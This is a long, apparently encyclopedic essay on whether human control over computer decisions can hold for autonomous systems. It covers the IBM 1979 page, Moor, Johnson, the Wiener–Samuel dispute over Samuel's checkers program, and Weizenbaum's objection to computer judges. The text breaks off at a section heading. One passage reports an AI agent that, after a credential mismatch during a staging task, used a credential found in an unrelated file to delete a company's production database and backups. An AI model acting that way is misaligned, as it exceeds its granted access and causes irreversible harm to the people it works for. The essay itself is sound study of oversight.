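# Human control over decisions made by computers, and whether it can hold for autonomous systems

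## The requirement and the argument behind it

Human control over computer decisions is the requirement that people keep the power to set, change or stop what a computer does, and that a person is accountable for the result. People have demanded this since the early decades of computing, at first for programs that played games or gave advice, and now for weapons, cars and AI agents (programs that use a language model to pursue a goal through software tools, websites or other programs).

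A much-quoted statement of the requirement is a single page from a training session at the computer company IBM, supposedly held in 1979. The page consists of two sentences in capital letters: "A computer can never be held accountable" and "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

The date rests on one person's word. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a February 2017 tweet, whose author confirmed that the page came from internal IBM training in 1979. According to Jonty Wareing, who investigated, someone had found the page among their father's work documents. The tweet's author wrote in 2021 that a flood had destroyed the original two years earlier. Wareing also wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist searched several times and found nothing. That is weak evidence about the page's origin, because branch offices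 apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

On the forum Metabunk, one contributor doubted the date, while another thought a hoax unlikely because the photograph shows a hole-punched sheet with the text of other pages visible through the paper. Bonderud (2025) quotes the line in *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Asked whether companies should use AI for management decisions, Bonderud answers "Maybe".

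The text visible through the paper suggests that the trainers were thinking of a machine that does what a programmer told it to do, and that they worried about managers who would use it to avoid accountability. Under the heading "The computer mandate", it describes a computer as having whatever authority its social environment grants it, a responsibility to perform as the programmer directed beforehand, and no accountability. A list of "travesties" includes "computer as manager" and "computer as God".

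The page's argument assumes that whoever makes a management decision must also be the one who answers for it. Without that assumption, a computer's inability to answer for a decision doesn't rule out letting it make one. A Metabunk contributor rejected the assumption, arguing that whoever delegated their authority to the machine is accountable.

### The argument in three steps

A fuller argument for human control begins with what a computer is and what it can understand:

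1. A computer only facilitates a decision that a human being makes.
2. A computer cannot comprehend what the decision means ethically.
3. Therefore a human being must keep control of the decision.

Recent documents of the Catholic Church contain all three steps. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025) treats AI as a tool that should complement human intelligence. According to the summary in the Vatican's newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano (2025), AI remains a "machine" without moral responsibility, which stays with the people who design and use it. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), adds the second step, that AI systems have no moral conscience and "do not understand what they produce". The pope draws the conclusion in a passage on war, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026): the decision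 to use lethal force "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

The argument does not depend on religious premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Deborah Johnson defends something close to the first step. She argues that computers carry the intentions of the people who design and use them, and would do nothing without human activity. Bernd Stahl defends the second step. He argues that understanding a moral statement requires taking part in the form of life in which it has meaning, and that computers do not take part in it.

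The steps serve different purposes, and it is easy to use one where the argument needs the other. If computers only ever facilitated human decisions, every decision that came out of a computer would already be a human decision. People would satisfy the requirement automatically, and the IBM page would forbid something that could not happen.

Whether the claim is true depends on how much the word "facilitates" covers. Kari Gwen Coleman's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, reports a distinction made by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn. An open-loop system recommends a course of action to a person, who may or may not follow it. A closed-loop system makes the decision and acts on it without human oversight. The claim is plainly true of open-loop systems, at least in principle. For closed-loop systems, the only human decision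 is the earlier, more general one to install the system and let it run. Johnson's point still holds for them, but it shows only that what the computer does can be traced back to people, not that any person chose the particular act.

The philosopher James Moor made a sharper objection in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979), published the same year as the IBM page. He argued that the claim that computers never decide, and that humans merely use them to decide, confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Power depends on position and authority. Only one person at a time has the power to make a US president's decisions, although many people may have the ability. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Moor thought people can hand power to a computer in the same way, and that "to delegate decision making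 power is to delegate control".

Moor also shared the premise of the IBM page. "One cannot sue a computer", he wrote, and he held that computers are neither legally nor morally responsible for their decisions. But he drew a much weaker conclusion, that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the computer is, how anyone has demonstrated that competence, and why a computer should make this decision rather than a person. He would bar computers only from decisions about our basic goals and values and the priorities among them. Computers' lack of accountability therefore does not settle by itself whether they should make management decisions, because it supports a duty to supervise them at least as well as it supports a ban.

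The second step gives people a reason to want control. If a program cannot understand what it means for a family to lose its home, someone who can should be able to step in. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held that computers should not judge court cases at all, while others dispute that a computer must lack this kind of understanding. But a reason to want control does not show that people can have it. A hospital may have good reasons to want a doctor at every bedside overnight and still not have enough doctors.

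The second step also does not show that people would use their control well. Moor asked his readers to imagine that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers cause, and that the accident rate soars whenever people override them. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral argument for not allowing the override. The example was hypothetical in 1979, and it does not refute the requirement. But a machine with no idea why a death matters may still be better at preventing deaths, so the case for control also has to explain what the person in control would add.

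Finally, the conclusion has weaker and stronger versions. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, discusses a principle called "Human Control", under which humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A person could meet this requirement, as worded, with one choice made before the system starts. Kuflik's *Computers in control* (1999) sets a stronger requirement. People can reasonably defer to a computer that has greater expertise, but they must be prepared to review at least periodically whether it still works as they authorised it to, and to revoke its authority if it does not. The philosopher John Ladd went further still, holding that where a computer error could be disastrous, people must preserve their ability to intervene and take back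 control. Coleman counts Ladd, Moor and Kuflik among those who agree that people cannot responsibly hand all responsibility to computers, but there is disagreement about how much control people must keep and how often they must use it.

### Three parts of control

Human control, in the full sense, is the power to set, change or stop what a system does, together with the knowledge and time needed to use that power. People who demand it usually also want a person who can answer for the outcome. Power, the knowledge and time to use it, and responsibility often go together, so people tend to call all of them "control", but a person can have some of them without the others.

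A bank clerk might handle applications for small loans using a program that reads each one and returns "approve" or "refuse". The clerk can overrule the program by pressing a button, but the screen doesn't show the program's reasons. The program may refuse a student because she has no credit history, which the bank is willing to overlook in students, if nobody built it to take student status into account. It may also refuse her because of a real problem with her debts. The clerk has full power over the decision, but can't tell from the screen which reason applies and so has no good way to judge whether to overrule the refusal.

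Small changes to the arrangement remove other parts. If the bank displays the reasons but disables the button, the clerk understands the decision but cannot alter it. If it provides both but expects the clerk to clear an application every twenty seconds, the clerk has the power to alter the decision but not the time to weigh the reasons first. In all these versions, the bank can still print the clerk's name at the bottom of the letter, and the student who complains will complain to the clerk.

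Operators can lack the knowledge they need even when a machine displays information, if the display does not help them tell a dangerous fault from a trivial one. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that one operator testified she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to give an overdose.

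Assigning responsibility fairly afterwards depends on the other two parts. Philosophers commonly require that a person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Trystan Goetze starts from the IBM page and shows how computers undermine the first two conditions. Nobody controls a decision that a system makes without anyone's approval, or can foresee what might follow if the system's decisions are unpredictable. The result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

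Institutions can assign blame without regard to fairness. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who are held responsible for an accident although they had little or no control over the system. The clerk who has a button but is given no reasons could easily become one. Goetze, by contrast, argues that the makers and users of a computer system have a duty to take responsibility for its decisions, similar to the duty parents have for their children. Parents do not fully control their children and cannot always foresee what they will do, yet others expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Such a duty would give the student someone to turn to, but it would not prevent the wrong refusal.

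"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for control that is more than formal, in which a person can influence the outcome and fairly be held responsible for it. People disagree about exactly what it requires.

### Autonomous systems and the loop

An autonomous system is one that, once started, selects and carries out actions without a person choosing each of them. Computer scientists use the term similarly, to mean the ability to perform complex tasks independently, in unpredictable environments and over long periods. Autonomy in this sense does not imply free will. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Wheeler distinguishes this milder sense, in which people cede a significant degree of control to a system, from a stronger one in which a machine generates its own goals. A self-driving car is autonomous in the milder sense, which is enough to raise concerns about who controls it.

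Engineers and military planners describe a person's position by reference to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts:

| Position | What the person does | The loan program |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | The clerk confirms every loan |
| On the loop | Watches and can intervene | The program grants loans while the clerk monitors them and can halt it |
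| Out of the loop | Has no part once the system has started | The program grants loans overnight in an empty office |

Being in or out of the loop does not by itself determine how much control a person has. A clerk in the loop who confirms everything unread controls very little. A manager out of the loop may still control a good deal through prior limits, which are bounds on place, time, target or permitted action that people set before a system starts. If the overnight program cannot lend more than 500 dollars to anyone, or more than 20,000 dollars in total, the manager has limited in advance how much it can lose that night.

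### Acts that nobody predicted

Prior limits work best when people know what kinds of act to limit, and autonomous systems can surprise people in two ways. An act is unpredicted in detail when people intended that kind of act but did not foresee the particular one. For example, the manager does not know which applicants the program will accept tonight, and would not need the program if the answer were already known. An act is unpredicted in kind when nobody had considered that kind of act.

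Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes what seems to have been an act of this second sort. Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental platform PocketOS, had given an AI agent a routine task in a staging environment, where programmers can try things out away from the live service. When the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it searched for another credential, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume, along with the company's production database and the backups. Thirty hours later Crane was still working to restore service. The staging environment was a kind of prior limit, meant to keep mistakes away from customers, but it did not protect them once the agent had found a credential that worked outside it.

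The line between the two kinds of surprise moves as people gain experience. Friedman discusses a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, in the early days of the internet. It spread much faster than he had expected. She asks whether he was negligent, given how little anyone then knew about such programs. Nobody would accept the same excuse today. Whether a surprise counts as unpredicted in kind therefore depends on who was in charge and what they could have learned by then, and after each new sort of accident, the next person should consider more possibilities. This may help prevent future accidents, but it did not help Crane stop a deletion that had not occurred to him.

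The question is whether human control still means anything when a system does things that nobody planned or predicted. Eight cases help answer it, from a checkers program of the 1950s to the AI agents of 2026. In most of them, people have relied on one of five methods of control: approving each decision, overruling the machine within seconds, watching it, setting limits beforehand, or keeping an off switch.

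## Samuel's checkers program and whether computers only carry out human decisions

The claim that a computer only facilitates a human decision is hard to maintain for a program that learns, because its later choices depend on numbers that no person set. One of the earliest such programs played checkers (draughts). In 1955, Arthur Samuel of IBM completed the first version that could learn. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who had written the program.

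### How the program chose a move

No computer could play checkers by trying every possibility. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10^40 choices of move, and would take 10^21 centuries even at three choices per billionth of a second. His program therefore looked only a short way ahead, usually working out every legal move, every reply to each move, and every answer to each reply. It looked further if a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading. The program usually took about 30 seconds to move.

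At the end of each line of play, the program scored the resulting position by adding up a number of features, each multiplied by a weight:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Each feature compared the two sides in one respect, such as how freely their pieces could move, and its weight determined how much it counted. Because the opponent would not help the program reach the position with the highest score, the program used a procedure called minimax. It worked backwards from the end of each line of play, assuming that the program would always pick its best move and that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program.

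In an invented example with only two features, control of the centre and mobility, the program has to choose between two moves:

| Move | Centre | Mobility | Score with weights 6 and 1 | Score with weights 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| B | 0 | +3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

The program plays A with the first pair of weights. If learning then lowers the weight on the centre from 6 to 4, it plays B in the same position. The programmer wrote the rule that the program plays the move with the highest score, but did not choose B, and would have to look up the current weights to know the program would play it.

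### How the weights changed

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions with their scores, eventually about 53,000 of them. When a stored position came up again during a search, its score already reflected an earlier search, so the program could in effect search further ahead. Rote learning did not change the weights, but the other kind, which he called learning by generalization, did.

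The program learned without being told which of its moves were good, by comparing the score it had given a position at its previous turn with the score it got one turn later by looking ahead from the new position. Samuel treated the later score as more reliable because it took in more of the game. If it was higher than the earlier score, the program had undervalued the earlier position, and the features that had raised that position's score needed more weight; if it was lower, they needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature had agreed with these corrections, and set the weights from that record. It used 16 features at a time, held 22 in reserve, and replaced any feature in use that repeatedly proved to be of little value.

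For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. When Alpha had lost a few times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck in a poor way of playing.

In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program during this series called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel then made the learning more stable and ran a second series. After 13 or 14 games, it became clear that many features had started with the wrong sign, so the program had been counting advantages as drawbacks or drawbacks as advantages. The learning procedure corrected the signs without Samuel having to work out which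 were wrong.

Samuel did not let the program change the weight of one feature, the relative number of pieces. He described this feature as one of the instructions that defined the program's task. If he had reversed the sign of that weight, the program would have learned to play increasingly good "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

The fixed feature also prevented the program from learning a score that never changed. The learning procedure adjusted the weights to make earlier scores agree with later ones, and a constant score does this perfectly. Samuel noted that without the fixed feature, the program might have ended up counting the squares on the board, which are the same in every position. He therefore could not safely let the program set its own goal, although he let it choose the weights and the moves.

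### The dispute in *Science*

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener drew a general warning from these checkers programs. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People often took this belief to mean that a man-made machine "must remain continually subject to man", so that they could interfere with it or change its policy at any time.

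Wiener's main argument was about speed. He allowed that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But machines act much faster than people, so people may not understand a machine until it has finished its task, when their criticism comes too late to make any difference. Similarly, a driver whose brakes work can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly.

Wiener also argued that automatic programming removes from the minds of designers and operators "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. They may then be able to stop the machine but lack the information to know when they should. Wiener compared them to patients with a form of ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory run by a program that maximizes output.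 The owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had enough time to turn off the factory but didn't know it was necessary, so Wiener's warning also applies to machines that are not especially fast.

Samuel's program is weaker evidence for the warning than Wiener thought. Wiener wrote that checkers machines could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours (Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10), and that they therefore "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them. But a programmer can lose to a machine and still control it. Samuel could no longer foresee the program's moves, and for a while he could not match them. He could still change its settings by hand or return it to an earlier state if the learning went wrong, and a bad move had no consequences outside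 the game.

Wiener's imagined war machine is a better example. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Its operators would have very little time to notice the mistake, and they would not have seen it during training unless they had thought to question the rules.

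Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In excerpts from Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, its output contains only what has been put in. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

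The phrase "subsidiary intentions" has to cover even the weights Samuel's program ended up with. He did not choose them, but he wrote the procedure that produced them, and in his view that is enough to make them derived from his intentions. A result then counts as "put in" as long as it came from a process that a person designed and started, even if that person did not know what the result would be.

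Wiener made much the same point in *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated 1963. He granted that the designer had built the program's intelligence into it "in one sense", but denied that the designer must have foreseen all of its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no difficulty beating his own program, but it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. Samuel was not an expert at checkers, and he was able to win again after more instruction and practice. Wiener had argued in 1960 that people's understanding of their machines needs to develop as fast as the machines' performance. In this one case a person did catch up, but checkers is a slow game and Samuel had as long as he liked to study it.

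Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as "almost paranoid" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines come from our own stupidities and shortcomings, which the machines embody, and not from any will of their own.

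Wiener could have accepted that description in 1960 without giving up his warning. In his examples of the bottle factory and the war machine, the machine has no will of its own. People give it a badly chosen goal and then fail to stop it in time.

### Whether the origin of a goal settles who controls the act

Samuel may have been right about where a machine's goals come from, but that would not settle who controls what the machine does. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener retells, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away. The goal comes entirely from the boy, but he nearly drowns because he does not know the words to stop the broom.

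Give-away checkers would have been a much milder case. If Samuel had entered the wrong sign for the number of pieces, his instruction would have made the program throw pieces away, but he would probably have noticed within a game or two and could then have corrected it. A mistake in one of the stranger features would have been harder to see. Samuel had found some of these more or less by accident, including one that measured how the pieces were spread about a diagonal of the board, and they had nothing to do with the usual wisdom about checkers. In all these cases a person supplied the goal, but could control the result only by noticing the problem and having the means and time to deal with it.

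People can also control things whose goals they did not supply. A dog wants to chase cats without being taught to, but its owner can stop it with a leash. Giving something its goals is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for controlling it.

Knowing where a machine's goals came from does help people know where to look when something has gone wrong. It also answers the fear behind the writer Samuel Butler's prediction, which Wiener had taken up, that machines might come to rule mankind, to the extent that this fear depends on machines having a will of their own. Wiener was also concerned that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but that concern is about whether a machine would resist being stopped, which is a separate question from who gave it its goals.

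### The ability to decide and the power to decide

Moor separated the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, and used Samuel's program as his main example of a computer with the ability. He distinguished a narrow sense of making a decision, which is just selecting a course of action, from a broad sense that includes investigating and weighing the options. A tossed coin can make a decision only in the narrow sense. Samuel's program worked out the available moves, evaluated where they led and selected one on that basis, which Moor called "a paradigm of decision making".

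Moor considered two reasons for denying that the program makes decisions. The first is that it merely calculates a formula. But a human player could use the same formula, though much more slowly, and would still be deciding. The second is that decisions have to be conscious. Moor pointed out that people driving in heavy traffic make many complex decisions while thinking about something else. This counts against the idea that every decision must be conscious, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that only a being capable of consciousness can decide, since the distracted driver is such a being.

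One of Samuel's tests of his program clearly separates ability from power. He had the program follow recorded games whose moves checkers masters had judged best. At each turn it chose a move in the usual way and reported it, but then played the recorded move instead. The program had the same ability as in an ordinary game, where its calculation determined the move played, but it had no power. The difference came from the mode in which Samuel ran the program, not from the origin of its goals or how well it played. In the opposite case, two people who agree to abide by a coin toss give the coin the power to settle their dispute, although it cannot evaluate the options.

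Samuel's reply to Wiener is mostly about where the machine's ability comes from, whereas the demand for human control is about who has the power to decide. Samuel wrote in 1962 that some problems should "in all justice" go to machines. On Moor's account, giving machines these problems also gives them some control, no matter who wrote the program. People keep some control if they can take back the power to decide, but they need a way to know when to do so.

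Moor argued that a checkers program's record shows how competent it is, because a series of moves either leads to a win or does not, so nobody has to follow the program's reasoning. This partly answers Wiener's worry that designers lose track of the steps. Judging by record works less well where people disagree about which decisions are correct, as they often do about a professor's grades. Moor thought that in such cases one has to examine the reasons given for each decision. He described MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. A doctor could check its explanation before treating the patient. Wiener's war machine would allow neither kind of check, because it would have no record of real wars and there might be no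 time to read its reasons.

### Johnson on moral entities and moral agents

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, also holds that computers have no will of their own. She argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that they are moral entities rather than neutral tools, but that they are not moral agents.

She begins with five conditions that philosophers commonly set for an action that can be morally evaluated:

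1. There is an agent with an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and similar mental states, including an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Computers can plausibly meet the last four conditions. When the bank's loan program refuses the student, its internal state causes an outward event, and the event harms her. According to Johnson, however, computers cannot meet the first, because they do not have mental states. Even if someone described their states as mental, they would lack the intending to act, which comes from an agent's freedom.

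Still, a computer differs from a rock because people built it for a purpose and to behave in particular ways. When someone uses a computer to act, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action, and Johnson thinks moral evaluation should cover all three. One can criticise the loan program's rules as unfair without blaming the program, and the clerk who follows its advice is not the only person responsible.

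Johnson expected this to remain true of future computers. She held that they will be the "direct or indirect" products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they behave. In opening remarks for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), she discussed the claim that current AI is special because it operates autonomously and learns as it goes. She still called for holding humans accountable for what AI systems do.

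Her conclusion depends heavily on the first condition, which not everyone accepts. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. He requires, among other things, that it be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and that people can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Samuel's program might meet the first requirement within a game, but nobody needs to call it kind or malicious to explain a checkers move. A more capable machine might meet both. Johnson could reply that needing to describe a machine as if it had intentions does not give it any. Sullins puts "intention" in quotation marks himself, so the two disagree more about whether moral agency requires more than the right kind of behaviour than about what machines are like inside.

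Whether a machine is a moral agent matters more for responsibility than for control. People can control moral agents, as prison guards do, and can lack control over things that are not moral agents, such as avalanches. If Johnson is right that machines are not moral agents, people cannot pass the blame to them, but may still be unable to stop them. She writes that artifacts behave "from necessity" once people have created and deployed them.

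Johnson's and Moor's views are therefore largely compatible, since Moor also denied that computers are morally responsible. Moor worried that people who deny that computers decide will underestimate how much computers could affect society, while Johnson worries that people who treat computers as independent agents will lose sight of their designers and users. A bank can encourage both mistakes by telling its regulator that the program merely assists the clerk and telling the student that the computer turned her down.

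### What remains of the claim when a system learns

The part of the claim about origins holds for Samuel's program, because he supplied the rules of checkers, the goal, the list of features and the learning procedure. It applies less well to systems for which people specify fewer of these things. Samuel contrasted his method with what he called the neural-net approach, in which a randomly connected network learns through reward and punishment. He expected that approach to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical ones were a long way off. He also wanted his program to invent its own features, but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

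Today's language models are neural networks that develop their own internal features during training. Their developers choose the data and training method, so the models are still human products in Johnson's sense. But Samuel could print the leading features and their weights to see what his program was counting, while the developers of a language model have no comparable list.

The claim that computers only carry out human decisions is false for particular choices, such as move B in the worked example. Samuel wrote the rule behind each of the program's moves, but counting every move as his decision would credit him with playing better checkers than he could at the time.

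People can remain responsible for a computer's choice even though none of them made it. But looking at both the designer and the user, as Johnson recommends, may still leave a responsibility gap if both took reasonable care.

None of this gives people continuing control over a system that learns. Samuel had that control because he could reset the program, had time to do so, and could see from its games whether it was getting worse. He had also put the rules of checkers where the learning procedure could not change them. However much the weights changed, the program could only make legal moves, so only its choice among them could surprise him.

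## Weizenbaum's judge and whether a computer can grasp ethical significance

The second step of the argument for human control is that a computer cannot comprehend what a decision means ethically. Samuel's program did not understand what losing a game means to a person, but this did not matter because its moves could not hurt anyone. The limitation becomes important when a decision affects someone's liberty or sanity. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) took his examples from the courtroom and the psychiatrist's office. He had earlier written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, and had watched people attribute human qualities to it.

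### Weizenbaum's objection and Moor's reply

Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, if only by flipping coins in more sophisticated ways than a patient human could. He thought people ought not to give them such tasks because, although computers may sometimes arrive at correct decisions, they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* quotes a later part of the passage, where he calls the relevant issues ethical rather than technological or mathematical.

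Weizenbaum based this on a distinction between deciding and choosing. He regarded deciding as a form of calculation, which people can program. Choosing depends on judgment, which draws on things that aren't part of a calculation, such as emotions. For example, a computer could work out the range of sentences that the law allows for a burglary, but on this view it could not choose to be merciful.

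Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused "lack of information with lack of competence". Weizenbaum treated computers as outsiders to human affairs, like visitors who misjudge events in a foreign culture, but an outsider can be well informed. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one.

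The medical example makes the reply look easier than it is, because doctors usually find out whether a patient has recovered, while judges have no comparable record. Moor advised going by the reasons when the record is unclear, so people would have to examine the reasons for each of a computer's rulings. He thought a computer might conceivably give outstanding reasons, from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice. He also pointed out that Weizenbaum never made clear whether a computer's "bases" were its internal workings or the justifications it could offer, and had not shown that either must always be unacceptable.

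Moor was just as critical of people who trust computers too readily. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

Moor would still bar computers from setting our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because people would have no further goals by which to judge such a decision. If a computer decided to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare, it would also change the standard for judging that decision.

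This limit may exclude more than Moor supposed. He thought it excluded very little, since people rarely decide to change their basic values. But a judge who sentences a young burglar has to weigh public safety against the burglar's chance of an ordinary life, and the law usually leaves some of that weighing to the judge. The judge therefore decides which of two basic values takes priority, if only for that case.

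In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, a competition essay on an Oxford University website, Alrawashdeh (2023) draws a similar line between original and derivative decisions. Original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, call for independent thinking, while derivative decisions, such as refereeing a match, apply what someone else has already decided. She would bar computers only from original decisions. She classes judges' decisions as derivative because judges apply existing laws, so her argument would stop computers from making laws but not necessarily from judging cases. She admits that the line is often blurry, and the judge sentencing the burglar makes both kinds of decision.

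### Three meanings of "cannot comprehend"

Someone who says that a computer cannot comprehend a decision may mean that it lacks the relevant facts. A program that decides whether to evict a family may have no record that one of the children is seriously ill. Moor's informed outsider answers this version of the claim, because someone can give the program the missing facts. Testers can check whether the program can use them by describing a case and seeing which of the morally relevant facts it picks out.

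A second meaning is that the computer has the facts but lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes this from moral knowledge, which a person can get by taking someone else's word for it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses why relying on another person's word seems odd in moral matters. One possible explanation is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgments. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can:

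- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain why in their own words;
- conclude that the act is wrong when given the reason;
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case in which the reason is slightly different;
- supply the right reason when told only that the act is wrong, and do the same for a similar case.

Suppose a woman breaks a promise to drive a friend to hospital. A child may know this was wrong only because a parent said so. Someone who understands why it was wrong can explain that the friend was relying on her, and can see that staying at home would have been fine if the friend had already found another lift. People show these abilities in what they say about cases, so testers can look for them in a machine much as a teacher does in a student.

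The philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks this account is too narrow. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list cannot explain why first-hand experience matters for achieving it.

The third meaning is that a computer has never felt the pain or fear that gives moral facts their weight. Alrawashdeh holds that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain and know how unbearable it can be, and that they know killing is wrong partly because they are conscious and understand how grave it is to lose that. She writes that a computer might one day "know" the same moral facts, but only superficially.

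Tests of behaviour cannot settle this third claim. Language models learn from text by people who have suffered, so we would expect them to write convincingly about suffering whether or not they feel anything. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, describe a "facsimile problem", in which models may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding, and they recommend tests designed to expose imitation. Such tests might work for reasoning, since imitated reasoning should fail in unfamiliar cases. Feeling is harder to test for, because there is no agreed theory of which physical processes produce it.

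### Acting for the right reasons

Another argument is that there is something wrong with letting a machine choose, even if it would always choose the right act. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons, both distinct from the objection that they violate human dignity.

Purves and colleagues first object that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment. Even philosophers who believe in moral rules tend to agree that it takes sensitivity and imagination to see when a rule applies, and Purves and colleagues argue that machines cannot have these abilities. The objection was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that many people then expected that programmers would have to write a moral theory into a machine,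 or that it would have to learn values from people's choices. Instead, training on vast amounts of text, and then on instructions and human feedback, produced at least some kind of moral reasoning. A language model still carries out a calculation, but nobody had to write down the moral rules first.

The second objection has four steps:

1. An act can be morally deficient because of the reason behind it, even if it is the act a good person would have chosen.
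2. To act for a reason, an agent must have some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore a machine's acts are deficient in at least one respect, even when it chooses as well as a person would.

Purves and colleagues support the first step with the example of a racist soldier. He kills only people the rules of war allow him to kill, but he does it out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about him even if they could not fault anything he did.

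But people also accept good decisions from those who feel very little. A judge who has tried hundreds of assaults may feel nothing during the next trial, and a surgeon may operate better for being detached. An appeal court reviews how the judge handled the law and the evidence, not what she felt. Purves and colleagues consider a closer parallel to the machine, a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons at all. They concede that armies inevitably recruit a few such people, but think a policy of recruiting them in large numbers would be much worse, and they liken deploying autonomous weapons to such a policy.

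This is a reasonable answer, but it makes their conclusion fairly weak. Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Acting without the right reasons is then a moral drawback to weigh against the lives that better decisions would save, so their objection does not show that a person should overrule a machine that decides better.

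The detached judge is less of a problem for Alrawashdeh, because the judge has been in pain before and presumably does not want to die. Her example shows that people can decide well without feeling anything at the time, but not that something that has never felt anything could do so. People born unable to feel physical pain are a closer comparison. They have to learn from others what pain is like, as an informed outsider would, and nobody would bar them from a jury for that reason. But they have still felt fear and grief, so this comparison is imperfect too.

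No human being is. The question is then whether a lack of feeling leads to worse decisions, and this is something people can test.

### How people rate models' moral reasoning

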